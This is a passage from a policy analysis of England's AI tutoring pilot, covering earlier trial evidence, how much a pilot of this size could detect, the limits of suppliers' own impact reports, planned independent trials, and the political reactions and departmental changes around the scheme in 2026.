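Low use could also widen the gap between poorer pupils and their peers. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023), an American study of human tutors working alongside AI software, noted that pupils from low-income families were especially likely to have problems with engagement. But Tutor CoPilot worked in schools with many poor pupils, and Goblins seemed to reach some pupils with disabilities or limited English. In both cases, a tutor was present or teachers had set the work.

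A trial of Eedi planned for 2026–27 should give a more direct answer. It is due to include about 5,900 pupils in 236 classes at UK state schools, use a standardised maths test and analyse low-income pupils' results separately, according to J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap*. J-PAL is a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies.

### How old the models are

Most of these trials tested models that are now several generations old. The Year 10 reading study used GPT-3.5, Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, and the LearnLM trial used a model based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. LearnLM's developers were already advising other researchers to use Gemini 2.5 Pro instead when the trial's results came out in December 2025. Google had reached version 3.8 of Gemini Flash by September 2026.

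Newer models are much better at reasoning, and will probably make fewer mistakes and diagnose pupils' errors more accurately. The older results likely understate what a pioneer's tool can now do in these two areas, though factual errors were already rare in the LearnLM trial. Pupils' reluctance to use the tutor and their temptation to copy its answers depend less on the model's ability. A stronger model can also complete more of a pupil's homework, so pupils could leave more of their thinking to it unless the product built around the model prevents this.

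## How the pilot can show whether the tools work

The pilot gives companies a good way to improve their tools, and it should show whether pupils use them and whether teachers find them helpful. On the terms published so far, it can't reliably show whether pupils learn more. The government needs independent trials to find that out, and it has promised them without giving a design or a date. Most trials planned by other bodies will probably report at the end of 2027 or later, and several test other products.

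### What the government means by testing

In April the UK government promised that the tools would be "robustly tested in schools this year", but "tested" could mean several activities with different purposes.

| Activity | Who does it | What it can show | Where the commitment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the product | The company and its partner schools | Whether a new version suits pupils and lessons better than the last | Tender notice |
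| Reporting on impact | The company | How much pupils used the tool, and what they and their teachers thought of it | April press release |
| Independent trial | Outside researchers | Whether pupils learned more than they would have without the tool | i.AI's web page |

The pioneers' contracts are mainly for improving products. In its tender notice, DSIT told companies they would be "rapidly iterating on existing products" with their partner schools. A company might notice that pupils close the tutor after it asks three questions in a row, cut the number to two and see whether they stay longer. It can learn a lot this way from 30 pupils and a helpful teacher. But if the software changes every fortnight, a test at the end of the year measures the combined effect of a dozen versions, most of which are no longer in use.

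According to the April press release, suppliers will have to submit impact reports covering pupils and teachers at the end of the pilot phase. This requirement isn't in the tender notice or DSIT's award notice, so it is presumably in the contracts. Neither notice requires a randomised trial or an outside evaluator.

i.AI made the promise of independent evidence on its page *AI Classroom Tutors*, where it said that it and the DfE would measure impact through "rigorous, real-world trials in schools", including through the EdTech Testbed. This commits the government rather than the eight companies.

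### The limits of a company's own report

A company can most easily measure how much pupils improved between the start and end of the year. Even an honest report of that improvement can mislead readers about the tool's effect, because pupils in Years 9 and 10 improve anyway by going to school.

Pupils who start with low marks also tend to do better next time, whether or not anyone helps them. Suppose a school gives the tutor to pupils who averaged one standard deviation below the mean in an autumn test. Some of them are weak at the subject and others had a bad day. If the correlation between that test and the next is 0.8, the group will average only 0.8 standard deviations below the mean in the next test without any tutoring. Even if the tool had no effect, the company could report a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of a year of Khanmigo in Tennessee.

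Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve the problem, since keen pupils use the tool more. The government has not published a method for the reports, a common test or a commitment to release the reports in full. Each company will probably measure something different, and each will have a commercial reason to choose the measure on which its tool does best.

The reports could still be useful to officials, because each company will know how many pupils logged in during the tenth week, which topics they abandoned, how often the safeguarding alerts went off and how much staff time the tool took. Officials can use the login figures to identify, without a trial, tools that are unlikely to raise grades because few pupils open them.

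### No published evaluation plan

No evaluation plan for the pilot had been found by early December 2026. The procurement notices, the press releases and i.AI's page don't specify a main outcome, the number of pupils in a trial, a comparison group or an evaluator. The DfE knew evaluation mattered, because in February it had listed "evidence generation and evaluation" among the challenges it wanted to discuss with suppliers. Officials may have a plan they haven't released.

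Researchers normally publish such a plan before they see any results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering outcome afterwards. By the usual statistical cut-off, a useless tool will appear to help on any one measure 2.5% of the time. If eight companies with useless tools each tried five unrelated measures, the chance of at least one apparent success would be:

1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 64%

A press release about that one success could be entirely accurate, but readers would need to know about the other 39 results to see that the success meant nothing.

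### What the EdTech Testbed adds

The EdTech Testbed is the DfE's programme for trying out educational technology in schools and colleges. Bridget Phillipson announced £23 million for it in January 2026 (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *£23m expansion of school edtech and AI pilot*). The programme was due to start in September, last four years and involve more than 1,000 schools and colleges. More than 280 edtech suppliers had already expressed interest.

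The programme expands a much smaller scheme. The Department for Education's *Expression of Interest* invited schools to join a pilot of about nine months, including 6 to 12 weeks of testing and a "light-touch" evaluation. The department had committed more than £1 million to the pilot. It also published a scoping report on possible designs and their trade-offs, written by the Open Innovation Team, a research unit within government (Department for Education, 2025). For the larger programme, the department looked for a research company to evaluate the tools from the 2026–27 financial year to 2029–30 (Department for Education, 2026).

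The Education Endowment Foundation's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* describes two stages of work. Stage 1 consists of up to 100 rapid evaluations. In Stage 2, the foundation will spend £7 million on up to 15 randomised trials, or other robust evaluations, of the tools that looked most promising in Stage 1.

If each school joined one rapid evaluation, 1,000 schools would provide about ten for each. That is enough to see whether a product is practical, but not usually enough to measure a small effect on learning. The 15 larger evaluations would cost an average of about £467,000 each:

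£7,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ £467,000

So a proper test of one product may cost 50% more than the £300,000 that a pioneer gets to develop it. Officials could not reasonably have expected each company to pay for such a trial out of its contract.

The testbed is the most likely source of good evidence on the pioneers' tools, but i.AI hasn't said how many of the eight will enter it, or when. Under the two-stage design, a tool would have to do well in a rapid evaluation before it got a randomised trial. The testbed also covers products that reduce teachers' workload or help pupils with special educational needs, so AI tutors will compete with these for the 15 places.

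### What a pilot of this size could detect

The eight companies each needed at least 500 pupils in their partner schools, or 4,000 in total. Officials have published no design for a trial, so a rough calculation can only illustrate how large an effect researchers could find with that many pupils.

Suppose researchers use chance to give half the pupils the tool, then set everyone the same test. Even if the tool does nothing, the two averages will differ a little, because chance never produces two identical groups. The "smallest detectable effect" is the true effect that a trial has an 80% chance of distinguishing from this kind of luck:

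smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(4 ÷ N)

N is the total number of pupils. The square root is the typical size of a difference caused by luck alone, in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the usual limit on false alarms, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of success.

One company: 2.8 × √(4 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.25

All eight companies: 2.8 × √(4 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.09

A trial by one company could therefore detect an effect as large as the one Google reported in Sierra Leone, but would usually miss one the size of Tennessee's. If a tool raised scores by 0.08, a trial with 500 pupils would detect the gain only about one time in seven. The other six times, the company would find "no significant effect" even though the tool worked. The measured gain would have to reach about 0.18 to count as a success, so any successful result the company announced would be at least double the true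 gain.

The numbers are worse for disadvantaged pupils, the main group the government wants to help. The table assumes 25.7% of the pupils are eligible for free school meals.

| Question | Pupils compared | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Does one company's tool help its eligible pupils? | 129 | 0.49 |
| Do the eight tools, on average, help eligible pupils? | 1,028 | 0.17 |
| Do eligible pupils gain more than their classmates across all eight? | 4,000 | 0.20 |

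The last row matters most for the attainment gap, which narrows only if poorer pupils gain more than others. Even a trial that combined all eight companies could detect that extra gain only if it were at least 0.20, and few of the AI tutors in published trials have raised anyone's scores by that much. Leaton Gray (2026), in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, argues more broadly that producing better evidence about interventions is not the same as overcoming disadvantage. She is right that a tool can pass a trial without narrowing the gap. That is a reason to design trials that measure effects on the gap, and to be modest about how much any software can narrow it, but ministers would be no better informed without trials.

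Researchers can reduce these figures by adjusting for pupils' earlier results. If those results explain half the variation in final test scores, every figure above falls by about 30%, and the smallest detectable effect for one company drops from 0.25 to 0.18. Adding schools would also help, and DSIT has allowed for that from September 2026.

### Why it matters who gets the tool by chance

The calculation so far assumes that classmates can be in different groups, which is awkward with an AI tutor. Pupils share answers and log-ins, and a teacher who learns from the tool's reports that half the class can't add fractions will reteach the topic to everyone. The comparison pupils then benefit too, so the tool looks less useful than it is.

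Researchers often avoid this by giving the tool to whole schools. But schools differ from one another in intake, teaching and much else. Suppose 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools and the rest between pupils in the same school. If one company has four schools with 125 pupils each, and two of the schools get the tool, the smallest detectable effect is:

2.8 × √[(4 ÷ 4) × (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 125)] ≈ 1.11

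The first fraction is four divided by the number of schools. The 0.85 ÷ 125 shows that having more pupils in each school removes almost all the luck in the choice of pupils, but the 0.15 stays because there are still only four schools. To be detected, a tool would have to move an average pupil above about 87% of the comparison group. Even the 1.11 is too low, because the multiplier of 2.8 works only with a fairly large number of schools. With four schools, the multiplier should be more than 5, which raises the figure to about 2.1, a larger effect than any tutoring programme, human or AI, could be expected to have.

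With 32 schools, four from each company, the figure falls to roughly 0.4. To detect an effect of 0.1, researchers would need nearly 500 schools, or about half as many if earlier results explained half the variation between schools and half the variation within them.

Giving the tool to some classes and not others in the same school is a reasonable compromise. It keeps most differences between schools from affecting the comparison, though teachers with a class in each group may carry ideas from one to the other. Where schools group pupils by ability, researchers would have to compare classes of similar ability, for example by drawing lots to decide which of two middle sets gets the tool.

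### Combining eight different tools

The figure of 0.09 for all 4,000 pupils is close to the effects found elsewhere, but it applies to the average of eight products that may teach different subjects in different ways. If one tool raised scores by 0.30 and the other seven did nothing, the average would be about 0.04. The combined trial would probably not detect an effect that small, so the programme would appear to have failed even though one tool was excellent.

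Conversely, a positive average could lead ministers to say that "AI tutoring works", which would help a product that had no effect. Schools will buy one tool at a time, so they need to know whether that particular tool works.

Pooling results also has practical problems, because a French speaking test and an algebra test have no common mark, and converting both to standard deviations doesn't make a gain in one worth the same as a gain in the other. Pooling would make more sense for a feature that several companies shared. If five AI tutors each gave half their pupils hints before answers and the rest answers straight away, researchers could combine the five results to estimate the effect of giving hints first. This would also fit the contracts, which are for a common standard rather than for products.

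### Choosing what to compare the tool with

A trial measures the difference between the tool and whatever the other pupils do. Each choice of comparison leads to a different finding.

| The other pupils get | The trial shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | Whether the tool and the added study time help | It can't separate the tool from the time |
| Their usual homework | Whether a school should replace some homework with the tool | Some of them will use a chatbot anyway |
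| The same exercises with the AI switched off | What the AI adds | The company has to build a second version |
| A human tutor | Whether AI can stand in for a person | Cost |

Usual homework is the most useful comparison for a head teacher because pupils would otherwise be doing it. That homework now often involves AI. The Education Endowment Foundation cites a National Literacy Trust report in which 66.5% of 13- to 18-year-olds used AI to support their literacy and learning. An AI tutor may therefore help pupils more when it replaces an ordinary chatbot than when it replaces a textbook.

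The Education Endowment Foundation has already dealt with this in a trial of Aila, Oak's AI lesson planner, with 464 primary teachers in 108 schools. The comparison group had to avoid Aila but could use any other AI tool. The foundation reports that teachers in the Aila group still spent about 49 minutes less a week on planning. This result is about teachers' time, not pupils' learning, but the trial is a good model for the pilot because an independent body, the National Foundation for Educational Research, carried it out and compared using Aila with what teachers would really do without it.

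Comparing the AI tools with human tutors would test the government's central claim that AI can offer something similar to private tuition. To rule out the AI tools falling short by more than 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 3,100 pupils, half of them with a human tutor. At the National Tutoring Programme's full price of £670 to £720 per pupil, the human tutoring alone would cost over £1 million.

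### Tests without the tool

Pupils should take the final test without AI, just as they will take their GCSEs. The Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues showed how badly practice scores can mislead.

The test also has to be fair to both groups. If the company that makes the app writes the test, the questions may resemble those in the app, giving pupils who used it an advantage they wouldn't have in a different exam. An outside body should write and mark the test, and the markers shouldn't know which pupils had the tool. Holding the test several weeks after the tutoring ends would show whether pupils remember what they learned.

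### Pupils who stop and schools that volunteer

Drop-out can create an effect from nothing. As an invented example, take two groups of 250 pupils who would all average 50 marks, with a standard deviation of 10. The tool does nothing, but the weakest 50 pupils in the group that has it get frustrated, stop using it and miss the final test. Those 50 would have averaged about 36 marks. The average of the 200 who remain is:

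(250 × 50 − 50 × 36) ÷ 200 = 53.5

The tool now seems to raise scores by 3.5 marks, an effect size of 0.35. Real drop-out rarely follows such a simple pattern, but it usually makes the tool look better than it is, because pupils who are doing badly are more likely to give up. Researchers prevent this error by testing every pupil who was offered the tool, including those who never opened it, and counting each in their original group. The result then measures the effect of offering the tool, which is what a school would be paying to do.

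Use of a tool tends to decline even among adults who agreed to take part in a trial. In the Aila trial, 81% of teachers used the tool at least once, but they used it less often and in smaller amounts over the ten weeks. A six-week trial of an AI tutor could end while the tool was still new to pupils.

Assigning pupils at random makes the two groups similar, but it doesn't make the schools typical. The pioneers' partner schools chose to join a company's bid and will probably get more help from the company than later customers would. A fair trial in these schools could therefore find a real gain that other schools don't get. Independent trials also rely on volunteer schools, but researchers can recruit more of them and report how they differ from other schools.

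### The poor quality of existing evidence

The DfE has paid for a separate project, the EdTech Evidence Board, to judge the evidence that edtech companies already have. The Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body for teachers, ran the board as a pilot from April 2025 to March 2026. Companies submitted portfolios of evidence, and a trained panel reviewed them.

The Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026) sets out 12 criteria. Six are entry conditions, which include data protection, safety and a requirement that the product is already available to UK schools or colleges. That requirement would exclude an unreleased prototype. The other six concern the quality of the evidence, from whether research shaped the design to whether the product had "positive effects on identified outcomes". The most demanding points under that last criterion include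 looking for negative effects, showing long-term impact and helping to narrow attainment gaps.

The panel could apply the criteria flexibly, and a company can show "impact" through pupils' confidence or teachers' workload as well as attainment. Approval therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that pupils had learned more.

The findings came out in September. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the pilot found evidence was often "fragmented" and poorly matched to educational needs. Many companies made claims about their products, but most of the claims were "impossible to substantiate". Only a small number of companies took part, and they had volunteered for scrutiny, so the rest of the market may well be worse. The findings don't identify any of the pioneers or show that the products fail, but they suggest that officials should not rely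 on eight companies to evaluate themselves well.

The same weakness appears in the United States. EdReports, a non-profit that reviews teaching materials, found that only one of ten suppliers had outside evidence that its AI features improved results, Apfel reports in *Study*. EdReports also warned that suppliers update their AI out of users' view, which makes it hard for a school to know whether last year's evidence still applies.

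### The Education Endowment Foundation's trials

The best-designed studies due in 2027 are separate from the pilot. In June the Education Endowment Foundation opened a £2.5 million fund, slightly more than the eight pioneers' contracts are worth before VAT. *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning* (Kenney, 2026) reported that the fund was meant to fill an "urgent evidence gap" on whether AI deepens pupils' learning or makes them reliant on it. The foundation also wanted to know how the effects differ for disadvantaged pupils.

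On 27 November it invited state secondary schools to join three randomised trials:

| Lead researchers | Pupils and task | Comparison | Test | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verian | Year 9 maths homework for six weeks | Gemini's Guided Learning against usual homework support | In-class maths assessment | Up to 51 |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Year 10 science revision | Guided and standard modes of Copilot or Gemini against revision without AI | Unaided, one to two weeks after a revision session | Up to 63 |
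| University of Leeds | Year 9 biology | Learning with AI tools against learning without them | Learning, and retention about three weeks later | Up to 20 |

University College London and the National Centre for Social Research are working with Leeds. Their trial will also examine how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI, which matters because pupils in earlier research preferred the chatbot that taught them less.

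The Behavioural Insights Team's design is particularly useful because it compares guided AI, ordinary AI and no AI. It can therefore separate the effect of having a chatbot from the effect of making it hold back answers, as the DfE requires tutoring tools to do by default. Verian's trial can't separate these effects, but it lasts longer and is closer to how pupils would use a tutor at home.

The trials could involve up to 134 schools in total, at least four times as many as the pilot needed. They won't show whether any pioneer's tool works, and they don't cover English or languages. A good result for Guided Learning would give ministers more evidence about Google, which is no longer in the pilot, than about the companies still in it.

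### Whether the evidence will arrive in time

The government wants tools to become available during 2027. The dates for results below are estimates, since none of the organisations has announced one.

| Evidence | When the work takes place | Likely date of results |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' impact reports | July 2026 to summer 2027 | Summer or autumn 2027 |
| Education Endowment Foundation trials | Spring and summer 2027 | End of 2027 or early 2028 |
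| EdTech Testbed | September 2026 to early 2030 | Rapid evaluations from 2027, randomised trials later |
| GCSEs of the pilot's first Year 10 pupils | Summer 2028 | August 2028 |

The estimate for the foundation's trials is based on Aila, a tool that teachers used in the autumn term of 2025. The foundation's announcement of the results mentions the £2.5 million fund, so it apparently came out no earlier than June 2026, about six months after that term ended. Six months from the end of the summer term in 2027 would be January 2028.

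On this timetable, the suppliers' own reports may be the only new evidence on most of the tools when officials have to decide. Eedi is an exception, with a large randomised trial planned for 2026–27 outside the pilot. Officials could wait for the other results, but they would then miss the target. They could also launch in stages and choose at random which schools start first. England has more than 3,000 state secondary schools, so 500 could take part in the draw, with half getting a tool in autumn 2027 and the rest two terms later. That would be enough schools to detect an effect of about 0.1, and no school would have to wait long for a tool.

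## Support, opposition and political control

In a National Education Union (NEU) survey reported in April 2026, opponents of AI tutoring outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. Some school leaders welcome the pilot, while others would rather schools built the tools themselves. In July, a new prime minister replaced the ministers who launched the pilot, and it is unclear which department now holds the contracts.

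### The National Education Union's survey

Among NEU members in English state schools, 14% supported AI tutoring and 49% disagreed with it, including 25% who disagreed strongly, Kenney reported. Another 36% had no opinion. Among those who did have one, support was 22%:

14 ÷ (14 + 49) ≈ 22%

Kenney does not give the number of teachers who answered or the wording of the question, so it is unclear how the union described AI tutoring to them. A small sample alone is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between the two sides, since a random sample of 1,000 teachers would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Bias is a bigger worry, because members with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. More than a third may have had no view because they were judging a proposal for which DSIT had not yet chosen the suppliers.

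In the same survey, the share of teachers who used AI for their own daily work rose from 53% to 76% in a year. The most common use was making resources (61%), followed by lesson planning (41%) and administration (38%). This is compatible with opposition to AI tutoring, since a teacher can correct a worksheet before a class uses it but may never see what a tutoring tool tells a pupil.

Two-thirds of secondary teachers agreed that AI had weakened pupils' critical thinking, compared with 28% of primary teachers. These figures reflect teachers' impressions, but the secondary figure is more relevant because the pilot involves secondary pupils. It supports the union's caution. It could also support the government's plan, because a tool that withholds answers might be an improvement if pupils already copy answers from ordinary chatbots.

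### The objections and the government's replies

Opponents in the survey worried that AI would undermine relationships between teachers and pupils. They also said that disadvantaged pupils needed to work with people, and that the plan was a way to avoid giving schools more money. Kenney's report includes no direct reply from the DfE, but other government statements partly address these objections.

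The DfE says the tools will complement face-to-face teaching, and Susan Acland-Hood expects pupils to use them mainly outside lessons. If so, they should take up little of pupils' time with teachers. But a tool's reports on a class could still influence lessons, and the teacher may not know how the tool produced them.

The NEU makes a broader version of this argument on its website. *AI in schools and colleges* asks what authority teachers keep when algorithms choose what is taught and how, for reasons that "are not transparent". The pilot involves less automation than this, and teachers help to design its tools, but the concern is still a good reason to let teachers see the answers behind a diagnosis and overrule it.

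The government replies that disadvantaged pupils' families often can't afford a private tutor, so for many of these pupils the alternative to AI is no tutor at all. That is true for many families, but partly because of government choices, since the state paid for human tutoring until 2024 and could do so again. Research also partly supports the teachers, as AI tutors have generally done better in trials where an adult was closely involved. A school could meet both concerns by having staff run the AI sessions, but it would have to pay for their time.

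The UK government points to its other spending, on school connectivity and on testing edtech, but neither pays for tutors. The pilot doesn't replace a tutoring budget, because the National Tutoring Programme's subsidy had ended well before ministers announced the plan. The teachers' suspicion is more plausible as a prediction that ministers will find it easier to refuse money for human tutors once a cheap AI tutor is available. Ministers could address this by promising to fund some human tutoring alongside the tools, but the published plans for the pilot include no such promise.

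The NEU doesn't reject AI altogether. Its general secretary, Daniel Kebede, wants regulation so that schools have tools that "don't undermine learning". He told Kenney that AI would help only if schools used it properly, as part of a highly skilled profession. The Tutors' Association has a narrower objection, that pupils may use the tools with no educator involved.

### School leaders who support the plan, and those who would build their own

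Alex Russell, chief executive of the Bourne Academy Trust, was encouraged that the government was designing the tools with schools and planned some kind of quality badge for edtech. He told Kenney that schools needed to adapt quickly because pupils already had AI at home and would meet it at work. He also wanted schools to be "discerning buyers" that start with a problem and then look for a product to solve it.

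His argument about work has some support. In July the British Chambers of Commerce told MPs that 54% of businesses used AI, up from 35% in 2025. But a pupil who practises algebra with an AI tutor is mostly learning algebra, so the tutoring tools should be judged on how well pupils learn the subject. Schools would need to teach the use of AI separately.

Libby Hills, a former head teacher who founded Ed Technical, a podcast about AI in education, sees AI as a complement to human tutors that could do things people find hard to do for every pupil, such as give instant feedback. She distinguishes sharply between companies that have thought hard about teaching and safety and those that put their own brand on "a lightly adapted version of ChatGPT". Schools can't easily tell from a sales presentation which kind of company they are dealing with, so she wants benchmarks.

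Katie Sharp, director of education at the Great Schools Trust, would rather the government put the money into AI that helps teachers with planning, assessment and feedback, and into helping schools and trusts develop and share their own tools. In her view, tools trained on a school's own schemes of work have "far greater impact" than widely available products. She also warned that pupils could become passive or dependent without careful guidance.

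A school-built tool would solve one of the pilot's hardest problems, knowing what a class studied last week. Kenney describes a trust that has already trained its staff to use in-house AI based on its own curriculum. But Sharp offers no trial results for her claim about impact, and a trust that builds its own tutor must also handle safety testing, security and maintenance. A large trust might manage this, but a single school probably couldn't. As a compromise, the pilot's tools could let each school upload its own lesson plans.

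Teachers in Sharp's trust have also made deepfake avatars of themselves, which give catch-up lessons to pupils who miss school. A supplier might be unable to copy the idea in a tutoring tool because of the DfE's rule on characters that suggest a person.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, wants the government to go further than the pilot. Its paper *Generation Ready* proposes a free national AI teaching assistant for every school, with one mode for teachers and another for pupils to use during lessons. It cites NSWEduChat, a chatbot provided by the government of New South Wales, Australia, as a precedent. A single public tool would spare schools from choosing between products and could reach those with little money. It would also put the government in competition with the companies it is now paying. The institute wants ministers to announce in advance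 which tools the government will build, so that companies know where to invest.

### Ben Williamson's critique

Ben Williamson, who studies education technology at the University of Edinburgh, published a research article in 2026 on the policies that led to the pilot. According to Downes, he calls the government's approach "experimental futuring", which broadly means using experiments to bring about a future that officials already have in mind. On this view, the sequence of prototypes and pilots has an "anticipated outcome", a standard model of AI tutoring in schools nationwide. The tests therefore help officials decide how to introduce AI tutors but leave little room to decide against them.

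The order of events partly supports him. In December 2025 Olivia Bailey, then an education minister, wrote in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that evidence on generative AI in schools was "still emerging". Five weeks later, the government announced the tutoring plan. It then paid companies to help design a common standard before any of them had shown in the pilot that its tool worked.

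However, Acland-Hood promised MPs that the DfE would not go ahead if the tools didn't work. The contracts are consistent with that promise because they don't commit the government to buying anything. Officials have also shown that they can hold back money by making fewer awards than they could have in the second round of funding for teachers' AI tools.

But the department hasn't defined "work". It could, for example, have promised to drop any tool that failed to raise scores by 0.1 standard deviations in an independent trial. Without a threshold, officials could count high use or happy teachers as success. The promise is also easier to apply to a single product than to the whole policy. If five of the eight tools failed, the department could drop those five and build a national service around the other three.

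Williamson's claim is fair if it means that the government has made going ahead the default and that stopping would take a clear and public failure. It would be too strong to say that the outcome is fixed.

He also objects on democratic grounds, arguing that a national standard for AI tutoring leaves out the idea that AI may be "a social and public problem deserving of wider democratic deliberation". Acland-Hood's promise can't resolve this objection, because parents could still reject a tool that raises marks, for example over the data it collects or the extra homework on a screen.

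The government has consulted the public to some extent. In research published by the Department for Education, parents and pupils agreed on conditions for using AI in education. They wanted people to stay involved so that AI didn't displace teachers, and they wanted to be asked for permission before pupils' data was used. They also wanted strict oversight of technology companies. The pupil discussions linked to the safety standards came later.

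These exercises were mostly about how schools should use AI, and Williamson wants a debate that also covers whether they should use it. The government could reply that a small pilot will better inform that debate, which is reasonable as long as the debate happens before the national launch. If the DfE keeps to its timetable, that leaves only a few months in 2027.

### Who runs the pilot now that DSIT is gone

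The UK government published *Machinery of Government changes*, the official announcement of DSIT's abolition, on 22 July 2026. It divides DSIT's work among several other departments but doesn't mention i.AI, the tutoring pilot or the contracts.

| Work | New home | Why it matters for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector | Cabinet Office | i.AI builds AI for public services |
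| Government Digital Service | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | i.AI had been part of this service since 2025 |
| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | DSIT let the contracts as research and development |

The Cabinet Office is the most likely new home for i.AI because its new duties closely match the team's work. The culture department is also possible if the team stayed with the digital service. The business department, which Schools Week named in July as a possible manager of the pilot, now looks less likely. No official document found by early December confirms which department has i.AI.

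The suppliers' contracts should still be valid. When the government closes a department, it normally uses a legal order to transfer the department's contracts, rights and debts to a named successor. The DfE also keeps its part in the pilot, because the reorganisation did not move schools policy. The practical risk is divided responsibility, with one department holding the contracts and the rights to the standard, another employing the team that manages the suppliers, and the DfE having to persuade schools to use the results.

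The ministers have changed as well.

| Role | Before July | By November |
|---|---|---|
| Education secretary | Bridget Phillipson | Lucy Powell |
| Education minister speaking on AI and edtech | Olivia Bailey | Paul Waugh |
| Cabinet minister for technology or AI | Liz Kendall | Kanishka Narayan |

Powell, the education secretary, is the minister most clearly answerable for whether schools get the tools, because her department is responsible for schools and promised the tools. She first answered questions from the education committee in that role on 4 November, as Booth (2026) reported in *Lucy Powell's first education committee*. Narayan holds the new cabinet post of minister for AI, and Kenney found in July that it was unclear how involved he would be in the pilot. The prime minister has also set up an AI taskforce to lead the government's AI strategy.

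### The education committee's inquiry

The House of Commons Education Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines the DfE's work, is holding an inquiry into AI and edtech. The committee can question ministers and recommend changes, but it can't stop the pilot. The government normally replies to the committee's reports within two months.

The first hearing was on 7 July, about two weeks before the government announced DSIT's abolition. Kester Brewin, a former teacher who now works at the Institute for the Future of Work, said ministers had been "very strong on promoting the technical capabilities" of AI but had put less emphasis on how people would use it. In the transcript, House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he draws a comparison with coal mines after the Second World War, where researchers found that more specialised work did not raise productivity because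 it broke up the relationships between miners. Brewin feared something similar in schools. He recalled returning in September to find new equipment in his classroom with "no instructions".

His point fits the trial evidence that pupils' use of an AI tutor depended heavily on the adults around them. The pilot partly addresses this concern, because teachers work with the suppliers from the start. It will be harder to address later, when schools that had no part in the design get a finished product.

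Brewin also warned that AI companies' charges, which are often based on the amount of text a model processes, could "spike up, a little bit like an oil price". A school with a small budget might have to choose between paying an unexpected bill and turning the tutor off, while a richer school could keep paying. The government could prevent this by negotiating a fixed price per pupil, which would leave the supplier with the risk.

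Will Akrigg of the King's Trust, a charity that helps young people into education and work, described a survey of 2,000 young people in which 53% felt they had been left to work out AI on their own. The finding supports Russell's view that schools can't ignore the technology, though it isn't evidence for any particular tool.

After auditing ten edtech platforms, the EDDS Institute warned in written evidence of a system in which safety and accountability "are assumed, but not demonstrated". Ten platforms are too few to represent the market, but the ICO's audits found similar weaknesses in how companies handled data.

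By September the committee was hearing that schools wanted more direction. School leaders were struggling to respond to the rapid growth of AI, according to Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026). Two weeks later the committee's chair, Helen Hayes, argued in an interview that schools "urgently need" a framework for AI (Tes' *Helen Hayes*, 2026). The DfE already publishes long, detailed safety standards, but they are mainly for suppliers. A head teacher deciding whether Year 9 should use a chatbot for homework needs a much shorter and more practical document.

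### Whether ministers want chatbots in schools

On 17 November, Tes published *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). The headline paraphrases Paul Waugh's answer to a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots" and their potential harm. MPs had questioned Powell and her ministers in the Commons the previous afternoon (Whittaker, 2026, *Live blog*), so Waugh almost certainly gave the answer there.

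Waugh was most likely talking about general-purpose chatbots. Taken literally, his words could rule out much of the pilot, since many AI tutors are chatbots made for teaching, but he very probably didn't mean that. A week earlier, his department had proposed safety standards for edtech that cover AI tutoring tools, and it would make little sense to write standards for products that schools should not use.

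Even that narrower meaning is hard to reconcile with the Education Endowment Foundation's trials of Gemini and Copilot, both general-purpose products, which began recruiting schools later that month. Waugh's answer therefore doesn't seem to have led to a ban. The DfE could avoid confusion by defining which chatbots it objects to, for example any that a school hasn't set up for its pupils or that don't meet the safety standards.

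Waugh had been talking about the edtech market in similar terms for weeks. Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reported that on 3 November he himself warned of a "Wild West" and said the government was working on a code of practice for edtech products. The government was worried that companies were using "gamification", such as points and rewards, to keep pupils on screens for longer. The pioneers will have to take care here, because low use has been a common problem in trials of AI tutors and points and streaks are an obvious way to increase use.

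Sir Ian Bauckham, who heads the exams regulator Ofqual, has also called for restraint. In October he told a conference of academy trusts that "outsourcing" pupils' thinking to AI was an "assault" on human potential, according to Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026). He was criticising "undiscriminating" use, so his speech is compatible with a tutor that makes pupils do the work but would count against one that gives them the answers.

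### The Conservative pledge

The Conservatives, the main opposition party, want pupils to spend less time on screens. On 16 November their leader, Kemi Badenoch, and shadow education secretary, Laura Trott, promised to scrap on-screen exams and cut edtech spending by millions of pounds. Lucas (2026) reported in *Tories would scrap on-screen exams and cut ed tech spending* that secondary pupils would spend at most two hours a day on screens, including homework.

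That limit would leave room for an AI tutor. If pupils used one for as long as the most successful human tutoring, it would take 1.5 to 2.5 hours of a ten-hour weekly allowance:

1.5 ÷ 10 = 15%

2.5 ÷ 10 = 25%

But the tutor would have to share the remaining screen time with online homework, research and computing lessons. Schools would also need a way to count screen use at home, which would be difficult to enforce.

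The pledge is a change of direction for the Conservatives, whose last government funded the National Tutoring Programme. The DfE's first AI marking prototype also dates from their time in office. Labour has concerns about screens too. On the day it announced the tutoring plan, the Department for Education (2026) promised England's first guidance on screen use for children under five. The parties differ mainly over secondary schools, where Labour wants to test and certify products and the Conservatives want to spend less on them.

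The next general election must take place by August 2029. Unless the election comes early, the pilot will have finished by then and the first tools should already be in schools. A Conservative government could still stop paying for them, or end the EdTech Testbed before its last trials produce results. Schools and suppliers therefore have a reason to avoid contracts that depend on public money beyond 2029.
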